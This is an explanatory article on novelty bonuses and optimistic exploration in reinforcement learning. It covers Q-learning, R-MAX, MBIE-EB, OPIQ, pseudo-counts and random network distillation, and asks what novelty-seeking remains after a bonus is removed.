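# Novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning and whether the novelty-seeking they teach outlasts them

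## Reward, value and the problem of exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The agent has to gather its own data as it learns. If it never enters a room, it never learns what the room contains, so designers must give it some incentive to explore.

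One common way to encourage exploration is to give the agent extra reward whenever it reaches a state it has seldom or never seen, so that it comes to value unfamiliar places. Designers intend this novelty bonus to be temporary. It shrinks as the agent gets to know its surroundings, and designers can also fade it out or switch it off. Whether the agent still values the unfamiliar after the bonus stops depends on how it stores what it has learned.

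### States, actions and values

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as its position in a maze. An action is a move it can make there, and a policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The task reward is what the agent receives from the environment for doing what the designer wants, such as one point for reaching the exit. Research papers usually call it extrinsic reward.

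The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the total the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value, which is called the greedy action.

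Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of the discount factor γ with a column of three cells between two end points. The agent earns one point for entering the lower end point, the goal, and nothing for entering the upper one. With γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up, because it can eventually reach the goal either way. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 in the lowest cell, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the top one, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest route.

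Q-learning, a standard way of learning such numbers, consists of one line, which the agent applies after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent lands in, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action).

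That newer estimate itself contains an estimate. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it lets a reward affect choices made many steps earlier. If all Q-values in Murphy's column start at 0 and the step size is 1, then the first time the agent walks down from the top, only the lowest cell's value changes, to 1. On the second trip the middle cell's value rises to 0.9, and on the third the top cell's rises to 0.81. Value spreads backwards from a reward along the paths that lead to it. A novelty bonus spreads in the same way, because the update contains a single r, whatever its source.

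In small problems the agent can keep its Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. An update changes one entry and leaves the rest alone, so a state that the agent has never visited keeps whatever number the designer put there at the start. (Putting in a high number on purpose is known as optimistic initialization.)

A neural network instead computes Q-values from a description of the state, such as the pixels on a screen, using weights that all states share. An update at one state therefore changes the values of others, including states the agent has never seen. This effect, called generalization, makes learning possible when there are too many states to list, but it also means that nobody directly sets the value of an unvisited state.

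### Why random exploration fails when reward is sparse

As Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. A simple way to approach this is to choose some actions at random. An "ε-greedy" agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) class random action choice as undirected exploration. They contrast it with directed methods, which use what the agent has recorded to steer it towards states that it has visited less or that are likely to yield more information.

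Undirected exploration fails when reward is sparse, that is, when almost every state and action gives zero reward. Suppose an agent must cross a corridor of n steps, choosing left or right at each one. Choosing left ends the episode (one attempt from start to finish), and only reaching the far end gives a reward. Until it first succeeds, the agent has received only zero reward, so it has no basis for preferring either action. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20 that is one chance in 1,048,576, and adding ten more steps makes success about a thousand times less likely.

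*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) tests agents on such a chain. When the correct action was "right" in every state, an ε-greedy agent with a neural network solved the task, despite the calculation above. The figure of 2⁻ⁿ assumes that an agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability, independently at each step, and an agent with a network does not always do so. The paper attributes the success to generalization, since a network easily ends up giving the same answer in every state, and here that answer happened to be correct. Its main experiments therefore use a chain in which the correct action varies from state to state.

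*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) presents a harder version of the problem. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right, but it does not know which of its two actions will move it right in any given cell. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes to reach the chest, which is more than a quadrillion for N = 50.

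More sophisticated agents can do even worse. One that simply maximizes its expected reward stays away from the chest, because the chest is worth zero on average and moving toward it is penalized. An agent that explores only when its next step will teach it something also gives up, because once it knows which button means "right" in the first cell, pressing that button again brings a penalty and no immediate information. But an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise heads for it whenever it knows how, and learns the best policy within N episodes. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, which means seeking information that is several steps away.

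### The bonus, and what is odd about it

A novelty bonus builds this sort of optimism into the reward itself:

r = task reward + β × novelty

The factor β sets how much novelty counts relative to the task reward. The agent's software computes a state's novelty, in the simplest case from a count of visits, and the value falls as the state becomes familiar. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with a factor that can shrink over time, letting the designer phase the bonus out.

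With a novelty bonus, the agent's first correct step in the corridor takes it to a new cell and immediately earns a bonus. Bootstrapping passes part of later bonuses back to the values of earlier cells, which gives the agent a reason to return to the edge of the known region in the next episode. The bonuses can therefore guide the agent long before it finds any task reward, and the time it takes to reach that reward no longer has to double with every added step.

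The designer values novelty only because unfamiliar states may hold information, which may lead to more task reward. Murphy writes that the bonus will "hopefully" cause the agent to learn something useful. The formula includes neither the link from novelty to information nor the link from information to task reward. The agent receives one sum, in which a point for novelty counts exactly as much as a point for the task.

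*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a case in which seeking novelty does not bring the most information. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark. Playing shows changing digits and colours that follow rules the agent already knows. Inspection is more informative because an agent that inspects could still simulate everything the display would have shown, while an agent that plays cannot work out what inspection would have revealed. Yet under a count-based bonus summed over 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the maximum bonus skips inspection, because the display provides a wider variety of observations.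 The proof covers only the best policies for that bonus, not what a particular agent would learn in training.

An agent can also gain information that does not help it earn task reward. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* describes an agent that keeps walking around a room to see it from every angle because each view is new, even though its value estimates for the room are already very certain. Murphy gives a similar example from ordinary reward design, in which a soccer agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, places the standard novelty and curiosity bonuses among the methods that are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the task.

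### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, and terminal value if it is worth having as an end in itself. Philosophers more often call terminal value "intrinsic" value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains as the value a thing has "for its own sake". The word can be confusing here because machine-learning researchers call the novelty bonus an "intrinsic reward", meaning only that it is added to the task reward or replaces it.

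The distinction between means and ends applies fairly neatly to reinforcement learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a reward function to express a person's terminal goals, while values cover means as well as ends. In Murphy's column, the middle cell gives no reward, so its value of 0.9 is entirely instrumental. A novelty bonus is part of the reward, so it counts as an end, although the designer wanted novelty only as a means.

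Singh, Lewis and colleagues make a similar point in terms of animal psychology in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Primary rewards, like food, are built in by evolution. Secondary rewards are things an animal has learned to want because they predict primary ones. In an artificial agent, the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the learned values to secondary reward. Singh and colleagues class intrinsic rewards as primary. They also distinguish the agent's reward from the standard by which an outsider judges the agent's success, which in nature is reproduction.

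A secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating the animal without any such pairing. Under certain conditions, hungry rats will even explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat. We can't infer from this how an artificial agent will behave once its novelty bonus is removed, because evolution built the rats' taste for exploring into them and nothing in the experiments takes it out. When a designer deletes a novelty bonus, the agent loses its built-in reward for novelty and keeps only what it learned while the bonus lasted. The fact that novelty once earned reward does not establish that the agent learned to value novelty as an end.

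### Optimism on purpose and overestimation by accident

An agent trained with a novelty bonus will have some optimistic values, meaning value estimates higher than the task reward justifies. But Q-learning also produces inflated estimates without a bonus, and the two kinds of overestimate are easy to confuse.

Accidental overestimation arises because the update uses the highest estimated action value. Suppose that ten actions are all truly worth 0 and that the agent's estimates have random errors. The average estimate is close to 0, but the highest is almost certainly above 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum over m actions is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 1/3 for two actions and about 0.8 for ten. Bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier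 states.

The effect is large in practice. DQN, a neural network that learns Q-values for Atari games from the screen, overestimated the value of its own policy in all six games for which van Hasselt and colleagues plotted the estimates. In the two most extreme cases, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Their solution, Double DQN, uses one set of weights to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. It gave more accurate values and better scores on several games, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial solution.

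Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing overestimation with deliberate optimism. Deliberate optimism applies to states and actions the agent knows little about, and it fades with experience, whereas overestimation appears only after updates, when the agent already has data and its estimates look settled. While a novelty bonus continues, a high value for an unfamiliar state may accurately predict the total reward the agent will receive, and it becomes an error only when the bonus stops. If a trained network still assigns high values to unfamiliar states, those values alone do not show whether they are left over from the bonus. Comparing the network with one trained the same way but without the bonus would help to tell.

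## Optimism about unvisited states, in tables and in neural networks

A novelty bonus is one way to apply optimism in the face of uncertainty, the rule that an agent should treat an action it knows little about as if it were as good as possible. The agent then tries the action and either collects the reward or lowers its estimate and turns to something else. A cautious agent may give up on a good action after one bad result, or never try it.

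Optimism about unvisited states was long only a rule of thumb. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) recall that a well-known survey had listed it among "ad hoc" techniques and that a standard textbook had called it a "simple trick". They presented their own algorithm, R-MAX, with a proof that the technique works.

### R-MAX and the count bonus

An R-MAX agent models its environment with one entry for each action in each state, estimating the action's reward and where it leads. The agent initially assumes that every action gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives that reward forever. It computes the best plan in this model and follows it. When it first tries an action in a state, it records the actual reward. Once it has tried the action there often enough to estimate reliably where it leads, it marks the entry as known, replaces the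 imaginary destination with the observed ones, and plans again.

The agent follows its plan without having to decide whether to explore or to collect reward, and the proof considers two cases. If the plan keeps the agent among known entries, where the model is accurate, the agent earns about what the model predicts. That is close to the best possible, because the model doesn't underestimate the reward available. If the plan takes the agent to an unknown entry, the agent learns about that entry. This second case can happen only a limited number of times, because there are finitely many entries and each needs a limited number of visits.

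Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, R-MAX earns close to the best achievable average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem. Random exploration is much slower in the corridor, where the number of attempts it needs doubles with each added step. But a polynomial number of steps can still be enormous, because R-MAX marks an entry as known only after more than (4NTR/ε)³ visits. Here N is the number of states, R the highest reward, ε the error the designer tolerates, and T roughly the time the best policy needs to reach its long-run average. With ten states, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 64 billion visits per entry. The proof also assumes that the agent always recognizes which state it is in and knows the highest possible reward in advance.

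In R-MAX, an action's imaginary destination disappears all at once, when the entry becomes known. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a method whose optimism fades gradually. They call it MBIE-EB, for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The agent again keeps a model, and after each step it solves these equations for its Q-values:

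Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √N(s, a)

R̂ is the average reward the agent has received for taking action a in state s, T̂ is the fraction of those times that the action led to each next state s′, and N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The last term is the count bonus, and β sets its size.

The bonus uses a square root because the average of N independent samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as much data. A bonus that shrinks at the same rate can stay at least as large as this error however many samples there are. Strehl and Littman give a value of β for which, with high probability, the agent's Q-values never fall below the true values of the best policy. If an unlucky run of samples makes an action look worse than it is, the agent therefore still rates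 it highly enough to try it again.

For an action that the agent has never tried, N is zero and the formula is undefined. MBIE-EB therefore uses optimistic initialization, setting the Q-value to 1/(1 − γ), the highest discounted total any policy can earn when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The starting value provides optimism about untried actions, while the bonus provides it for actions the agent has tried only a few times.

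Its guarantee is called PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes" (the mathematical name for environments of this kind). With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee does not limit when those steps happen, so an agent can behave well for a very long time and then start making mistakes again when it reaches a part of the environment it has never seen.

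The guarantee also holds when some optimism remains. In the version that Strehl and Littman analyse, the agent stops counting after m tries of an action, so the bonus never falls below β/√m. They choose m large enough that the leftover bonus cannot lower the agent's return by more than the error they allow.

### Why a bonus of 1/N fades too soon

Kolter and Ng (2009) proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that if the bonus is never larger than β/Nᵖ for some p above 1/2, no choice of the constant β makes the method PAC-MDP. A designer who makes the bonus shrink this fast, so that the agent wastes less time on exploration, therefore loses the guarantee.

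Their proof uses a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. The other always gives slightly less than 0.75, and the agent already knows this. Suppose the bonus is 1/N and the fixed reward is 0.70. After 22 tries of the random action, the typical error in its average is about 0.09, but the bonus is only 0.045. In about 16% of cases, the action will have been rewarded on 14 or fewer of those tries. Its average is then at most 0.64, and no more than 0.68 with the bonus, so the agent switches to the fixed action. The random action's average and count then stop changing, so the agent keeps choosing the worse action forever. A bonus of 1/√N would still have been 0.21 at that point, enough to keep the agent trying the random action.

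Kolter and Ng still used the faster bonus in their own algorithm, as β/(1 + N). They proved that on all but a polynomial number of steps the algorithm comes close to the best Bayesian policy, the one that collects the most reward on average given the agent's prior beliefs and the time it has left. The Bayesian policy isn't PAC-MDP either, since it won't give up reward for information that can't make up the loss in time. In a small simulation with five states, averaged over 500 runs, the faster bonus collected more reward than the count bonus of MBIE-EB. Kolter and Ng also describe the case they used to prove that the faster bonus isn't PAC-MDP as fairly extreme, with only a small loss even at worst. A bonus of 1/N is too weak only for a designer who wants near-optimal behaviour in every possible environment.

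### How visits erase an optimistic value

Optimistic initialization can drive exploration without a bonus. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) gives an example with a single state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. Each episode ends after one action.

Suppose that both estimates start at zero and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. It has to pick its first action at random. If it picks the poor one, that estimate rises above zero while the other stays at zero, and the agent never tries the good action. This happens half the time. A novelty bonus added to the reward does not help. The agent receives the bonus for the action it has just taken, so the poor action looks even better next to the untried one. (An occasional random action would rescue the agent here, though it would do little for an agent in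 a long corridor.)

Now suppose both estimates start at 2 and each update moves the estimate halfway to the reward received. The agent happens to try the poor action first.

| Try | Action taken | Estimate for the poor action | Estimate for the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | poor | 1.05 | 2 |
| 2 | good | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 3 | good | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 4 | good | 1.05 | 1.125 |
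| 5 | good | 1.05 | 1.0625 |
| 6 | good | 1.05 | 1.031 |
| 7 | poor | 0.575 | 1.031 |

Every reward falls short of the agent's estimate. This lowers the estimate for the action taken and makes the other action look better by comparison. After the seventh try, the good action's estimate keeps falling towards 1 but never drops below it, so the agent never goes back to the poor action.

In a table, the agent's own visits reduce its optimism, so the designer doesn't need to switch anything off. But some optimism remains. The poor action's estimate stays at 0.575 indefinitely, well above its true value of 0.1, because the agent has no reason to try it again. This doesn't affect behaviour as long as a better action is available. If the designer later blocked the good action, the agent would take the poor one and soon correct the error.

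A starting value that is higher than necessary wastes time. If both estimates had started at 1, a single try of the poor action would have lowered its estimate to 0.55, and the agent would have chosen the better action from then on. *ReversedQ* (2026) makes this point about a recent table-based algorithm that starts its estimates at twice the highest total the agent could earn, because the proof of its guarantee needs the extra margin. Halving the starting value made a large difference in the paper's tests.

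The designer also has to know how large rewards can get. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) removes this requirement by dividing every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward the agent receives, then subtracting 1 − γ at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted subtractions add up to 1, so every true value drops by 1. An estimate of zero is then optimistic, as if the agent expected one more reward like the first.

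Machado and colleagues tested this on Atari games, using an agent that computes each value as a weighted sum of simple screen features. In *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road to score, the optimistic agent learned faster than the ordinary one. In *Private Eye*, where enemies cost points, the optimistic agent took much longer to learn that a bad state was bad, but with a high learning rate it also found much larger rewards than the ordinary agent ever did.

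### What changes in a neural network

An untried action keeps its high starting value in a table, but in a neural network, generalization can change that value before the agent tries the action.

A novelty bonus doesn't by itself make an agent optimistic about unvisited states, because the agent receives the bonus only for states it has already reached. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) describes such bonuses as retroactive. They draw the agent back to places it has been, but give it no reason to take an action for the first time. The paper calls this missing incentive "first-visit optimism". With a reward bonus, the value of an untried action depends on how the network happens to generalize from actions the agent has tried. If the network carries high values over from recently discovered states to their unexplored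 neighbours, the agent moves outwards. Otherwise, it may keep returning to the edge of the region it knows without going further.

Making a network's outputs high at the start does not reliably keep them high for inputs the network has never seen. The last layer of a network adds a constant, called a bias, to each output, and the designer can set this constant to a large number. Rashid and colleagues took ten networks, each mapping one number to another, and set the final bias to 3 so that the outputs started high for every input. They then trained each network on the same set of data points. The outputs changed at those points, but they also changed between and beyond them, by very different amounts from one network to the next.

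Part of the reason is that the bias contributes equally to every output, so when training lowers the bias to fit the data at visited states, the values of unvisited states fall by the same amount. The other weights are shared too, and their effect on unseen inputs is harder to predict. In the table, the poor action's low reward left the good action's estimate at 2, but in a network the same reward could lower both estimates, and the agent might lose its reason to try the good action before ever trying it.

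### Keeping the optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues' solution is to let the network's values be whatever they are and to add the optimism separately. Their algorithm, OPIQ (Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning), computes

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

where Q is the network's output, N counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and the designer chooses C and M. For an untried action the added term equals C. With M = 2, it falls to C/4 after one try and C/9 after two. Whatever training does to the network, the term for an untried action stays at C, provided that the counting method treats the action as new.

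The formula imitates a table in which each entry starts at a high value and is overwritten on the first visit. This has the same effect as starting the entry at zero and adding a large number while its count is zero. The OPIQ term is a smoothed version of that rule, because a network's output changes only gradually during training and may take several visits to become accurate.

In the two-action example, suppose the network's estimates start at zero, C = 1 and M = 2, and each update again moves the estimate halfway to the reward. After one try of the poor action, its estimate is 0.05 and its Q⁺ is 0.30. The good action still has a Q⁺ of 1, so the agent tries it next, and its Q⁺ becomes 0.75. The agent now prefers the good action, even though both estimates started at the lowest possible value.

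OPIQ uses Q⁺ in two places. The agent takes the action with the highest Q⁺, so it has a reason to try something new in the state it is in. It also uses Q⁺ for the next state when it bootstraps. The target for each update, in its simplest form, is

r + β / √N(s, a) + γ max [ Q(s′, a′) + C / (N(s′, a′) + 1)ᴹ ]

A state with untried actions therefore passes a high value back to the states before it, which gives the agent a reason to return to that state. C can differ between the two uses.

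The target also keeps the ordinary count bonus β/√N. Rashid and colleagues prove that the table version of OPIQ needs it when rewards are random. Suppose one action usually gives no reward and occasionally gives 1, while another reliably gives a tiny reward. Without the bonus, if the first action gives nothing on its first few tries, OPIQ's added term can fade before the agent sees a success, and the agent settles on the second action. Kolter and Ng found much the same failure in bonuses that shrink too quickly. With the count bonus and M of at least 1, the table version of OPIQ has a worst-case guarantee of the same order as that of the optimistically initialized algorithm it builds on.

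Rashid and colleagues then tested OPIQ with networks on three problems where reward is sparse. They compared it with several versions of DQN, including one that received only the count bonus. (In all three problems the software counts compressed versions of the states, so the counts are approximate.)

The first problem was a chain of 100 states. Moving right from the last state gave a reward of 1, and moving left from the first state gave 0.001. Which action moved the agent right varied randomly from state to state, so the agent couldn't succeed by repeating one action. Over 20 runs, OPIQ clearly did best. The agent with only the count bonus did not reliably find the large reward, though raising the output bias to 1 helped it a great deal. Subtracting a constant from every reward, as Machado and colleagues did, failed in every configuration, and the agents ended up collecting the 0.001 reward.

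The second problem was a maze that the agent saw as an image of 24 by 24 pixels, with a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. After a million steps, only OPIQ and its reduced versions had found the goal. Raising the output bias or shifting the rewards made very little difference, although raising the bias had worked fairly well on the chain. DORA, an earlier method, also failed. It measures novelty with a second network whose outputs start high and fall as the agent visits states. That network generalized too, so its outputs fell even for unvisited states and the bonus soon disappeared everywhere.

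In the maze, a reduced version of OPIQ used the optimistic term only for choosing actions and otherwise learned exactly like the agent with the count bonus. It found the goal, but that agent did not. So the count bonus was not enough by itself, and the agent also needed a reason to try actions it had never taken. But OPIQ without the bonus did noticeably worse than the other reduced versions, which surprised Rashid and colleagues because nothing in the maze was random. They suggest that the bonus helps by making the values easier for the network to learn.

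The third problem was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that researchers often use to test exploration because the player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time, and it explored many more rooms and scored much higher than the other methods. With only four runs of each method, the size of the lead is less certain than on the chain, but the ranking is consistent with the results on the other two problems.

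OPIQ depends heavily on its counts. If the counting method groups too many states together, an unexplored state can look familiar and receive no optimism. If it separates them too finely, almost every state looks new, and the agent explores states where the network could have generalized correctly.

### Newer methods

Two methods from 2026 also separate optimism from task values, but they estimate novelty with networks instead of counts. Wahab and colleagues train one network on the task reward and compute a separate value bonus, which they add only when the agent chooses an action. They generate several random networks and treat each as the correct value function for some unknown reward. At each step, that reward must equal the random network's output at the current state and action minus its discounted output at the next. A second set of networks learns from these rewards by bootstrapping,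 as the main network does. Wahab and colleagues then compare each learned network's output with that of its random network, and use the largest error as the value bonus.

The errors are likely to be large for actions the agent has never tried, so the bonus provides first-visit optimism. They also reflect the agent's uncertainty about later states, because the learners bootstrap. Under suitable conditions the errors shrink to zero during training, and the agent then acts on task values alone. But Wahab and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory guarantees this for ordinary networks. Their method outperformed two reward-bonus methods, including random network distillation, on several classic exploration problems.

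The second method addresses the same weakness that Rashid and colleagues demonstrated, but in estimates of uncertainty. A common way to measure a network's uncertainty is to train several copies and see how much they disagree. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained ten copies on clusters of data points and found that the copies also agreed in the gaps between clusters, where they had no data. An agent relying on that disagreement would treat the gaps as familiar. Adding a standard fixed random network to each copy did not solve the problem, but uncertainty grew with distance from the data when they used random functions that vary at a rate the designer sets.

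Their algorithm, DEVOTE, separately tracks the value of the task, the novelty of the current state and action, and the novelty that the agent can reach later. It also trains two policies. One maximizes task value alone, and the other maximizes task value plus novelty and gathers all the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues explain that the task network bootstraps from the first policy's actions because the exploring policy's actions would distort its estimates.

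They tested DEVOTE without task reward on three problems, including the grid with the hidden chest, here 50 by 50. It matched the best competitor's coverage of the state space on the grid and covered more than every competitor on the other two. On two robot-control tasks with task reward, it earned the most reward. Each average is over five runs, and none of the tasks involved learning from images.

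DEVOTE also revealed a practical difficulty with fading optimism. The novelty signal changes as the agent explores, so the network has to keep changing its outputs, and it can fail to keep up and go on acting on an outdated signal. In a U-shaped maze, a growing share of the network's units became inactive during training, and the exploring policy eventually stalled. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fixed this by regularly nudging the exploring parts of the agent back towards random weights, while leaving the task network alone.

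Some researchers want to do without bonuses. Their agents draw a random set of values consistent with the data, act on it for a while, and then draw again. An action whose value is uncertain will look excellent in some draws, and the agent will try it then. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) calls this stochastic optimism. It argues that a fixed bonus makes the agent visit every inferior branch until that branch's optimistic value falls below the value of the best route, which wastes a lot of time in long problems. The evidence from neural networks is mixed. In Diaz-Bone and colleagues' tests without task reward, an agent of this kind did well in one maze and gained little elsewhere.

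### What deleting the optimism would leave

Where an algorithm stores its optimism largely determines how much of it a designer can remove later. In MBIE-EB, the bonus is a separate term in the equations for the Q-values, scaled by β. If the designer sets β to zero and solves the equations again, the agent has nothing to unlearn, because the new Q-values depend only on observed rewards and transitions. The exception is any action the agent has never tried in a given state, which keeps its starting value.

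By contrast, when an agent receives a novelty bonus as part of its reward, its network learns to predict the sum of task reward and bonus, and the weights hold no separate record of how much each source contributed to a value. Stopping the bonus changes future updates but does not itself change the values already learned.

OPIQ falls between the two. If a designer deletes the count term used for choosing actions, that part of the agent's optimism disappears without further training. In the maze this was by far the larger part, since the best setting of C was 100 for choosing actions, ten times the reward at the goal, and 0.01 for bootstrapping. But the bootstrapping term and the count bonus both entered the targets that the network learned from, so some of their effect remains in the weights. Rashid and colleagues did not test an agent after removing the term for choosing actions, so the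 practical effect of removing it is unknown.

The two newer methods should leave less novelty-seeking behind, because their task networks never receive the novelty signal as reward. With Wahab and colleagues' method, the designer can drop the value bonus and let the agent act on task values alone. With DEVOTE, the designer can run the policy trained only on task value. DEVOTE's exploring policy, however, learned to seek novelty, and its weights store that tendency. If the designer froze and deployed this policy, deleting the novelty estimates would not change its behaviour.

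## Measuring novelty: counts, pseudo-counts and random network distillation

MBIE-EB and OPIQ both count visits, which works when an agent keeps returning to exactly the same states. An agent that sees its environment as images almost never does. Two frames of an Atari game are the same state only if every pixel matches, so a frame is new whenever an enemy has moved slightly or the score has changed. Nearly every frame therefore has a count of zero when it appears and earns the same bonus. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar frames.

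### Pseudo-counts

Their method starts from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible frame and updates those probabilities after each frame it sees. Let p be the probability of a frame just before the agent sees it, and p′ the probability of the same frame after one more sighting. If the model simply kept a tally, a frame seen N times among n frames would have p = N/n, and one more sighting would raise this to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues impose the same two equations on any density model and treat N and n as unknowns:

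p = N / n and p′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

The left equation gives n = N/p. Putting this into the right one and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose the agent has seen a frame twice in 20 frames and the model estimates probabilities by counting. Then p = 0.1 and p′ = 3/21, or about 0.143. The numerator is 0.0857 and the denominator is 0.0429, so N = 2, which matches the true count. The bonus 1/√N is 0.71.

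The formula becomes useful when the model generalizes. The model can then assign a reasonable probability to a frame the agent has never seen, if most of it looks like earlier frames. Suppose a new frame has p = 0.010, and seeing it once raises this only to 0.012. Its pseudo-count is about 4.9, so the agent treats the frame as if it had already seen it about five times. If one sighting had raised the probability to 0.06, the pseudo-count would have been only 0.19. A smaller rise gives a higher pseudo-count because it indicates that the model had already learned more about frames of this kind.

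Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts in *Freeway*. The chicken waited at the bottom of the screen for 250,000 frames, kept walking up for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero on the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slightly during the second wait, because the screen looks much the same whether the chicken is at the top or the bottom. By the end, the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times and had been in its starting position about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than these numbers and not in the same ratio, but the rarer event did have the lower pseudo-count.

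The agent's bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the frame's pseudo-count, a variant of the bonus in MBIE-EB. A new frame earns 0.5 and a frame with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, so most of the incentive disappears after one sighting. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

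The paper also compares pseudo-counts with the more direct idea of rewarding the agent for how much each frame changes the model's beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues prove that this information gain is at most 1/N for the models they consider. By Kolter and Ng's result, a bonus proportional to it would therefore fade too quickly to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, while a 1/√N bonus keeps that guarantee whenever the states fit in a table.

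However, density models are awkward to use. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, list three requirements: the model's probabilities must add up to one over all possible frames, the probability of a frame must rise every time the model sees it, and the model must update exactly once per visit. These requirements rule out many powerful networks and the usual practice of training on batches of past data.

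### Random network distillation, step by step

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which measures novelty without a density model. RND relies on the fact that a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data.

1. The designer creates a target network with random weights and never changes them. It turns each observation into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same list.
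2. A predictor network receives the same observation and produces its own list.
3. The squared distance between the two lists is the novelty bonus.
4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the observations that the agent has collected.

The predictor has trained often on observations from places the agent visits frequently, so its error is small there and so is the bonus. An observation unlike any before it gives a large error and a large bonus. The predictor does not reset between episodes, which makes RND a lifelong bonus, as opposed to an episodic bonus, which measures novelty only within the current episode.

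A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly, even on inputs it has never seen, and the bonus would then vanish everywhere. To test for this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that second digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. DEVOTE, the 2026 method that trains separate exploring and task policies, measures novelty in much the same way. Diaz-Bone and colleagues train a network to cancel out a fixed random one and use whatever remains as the measure of novelty.

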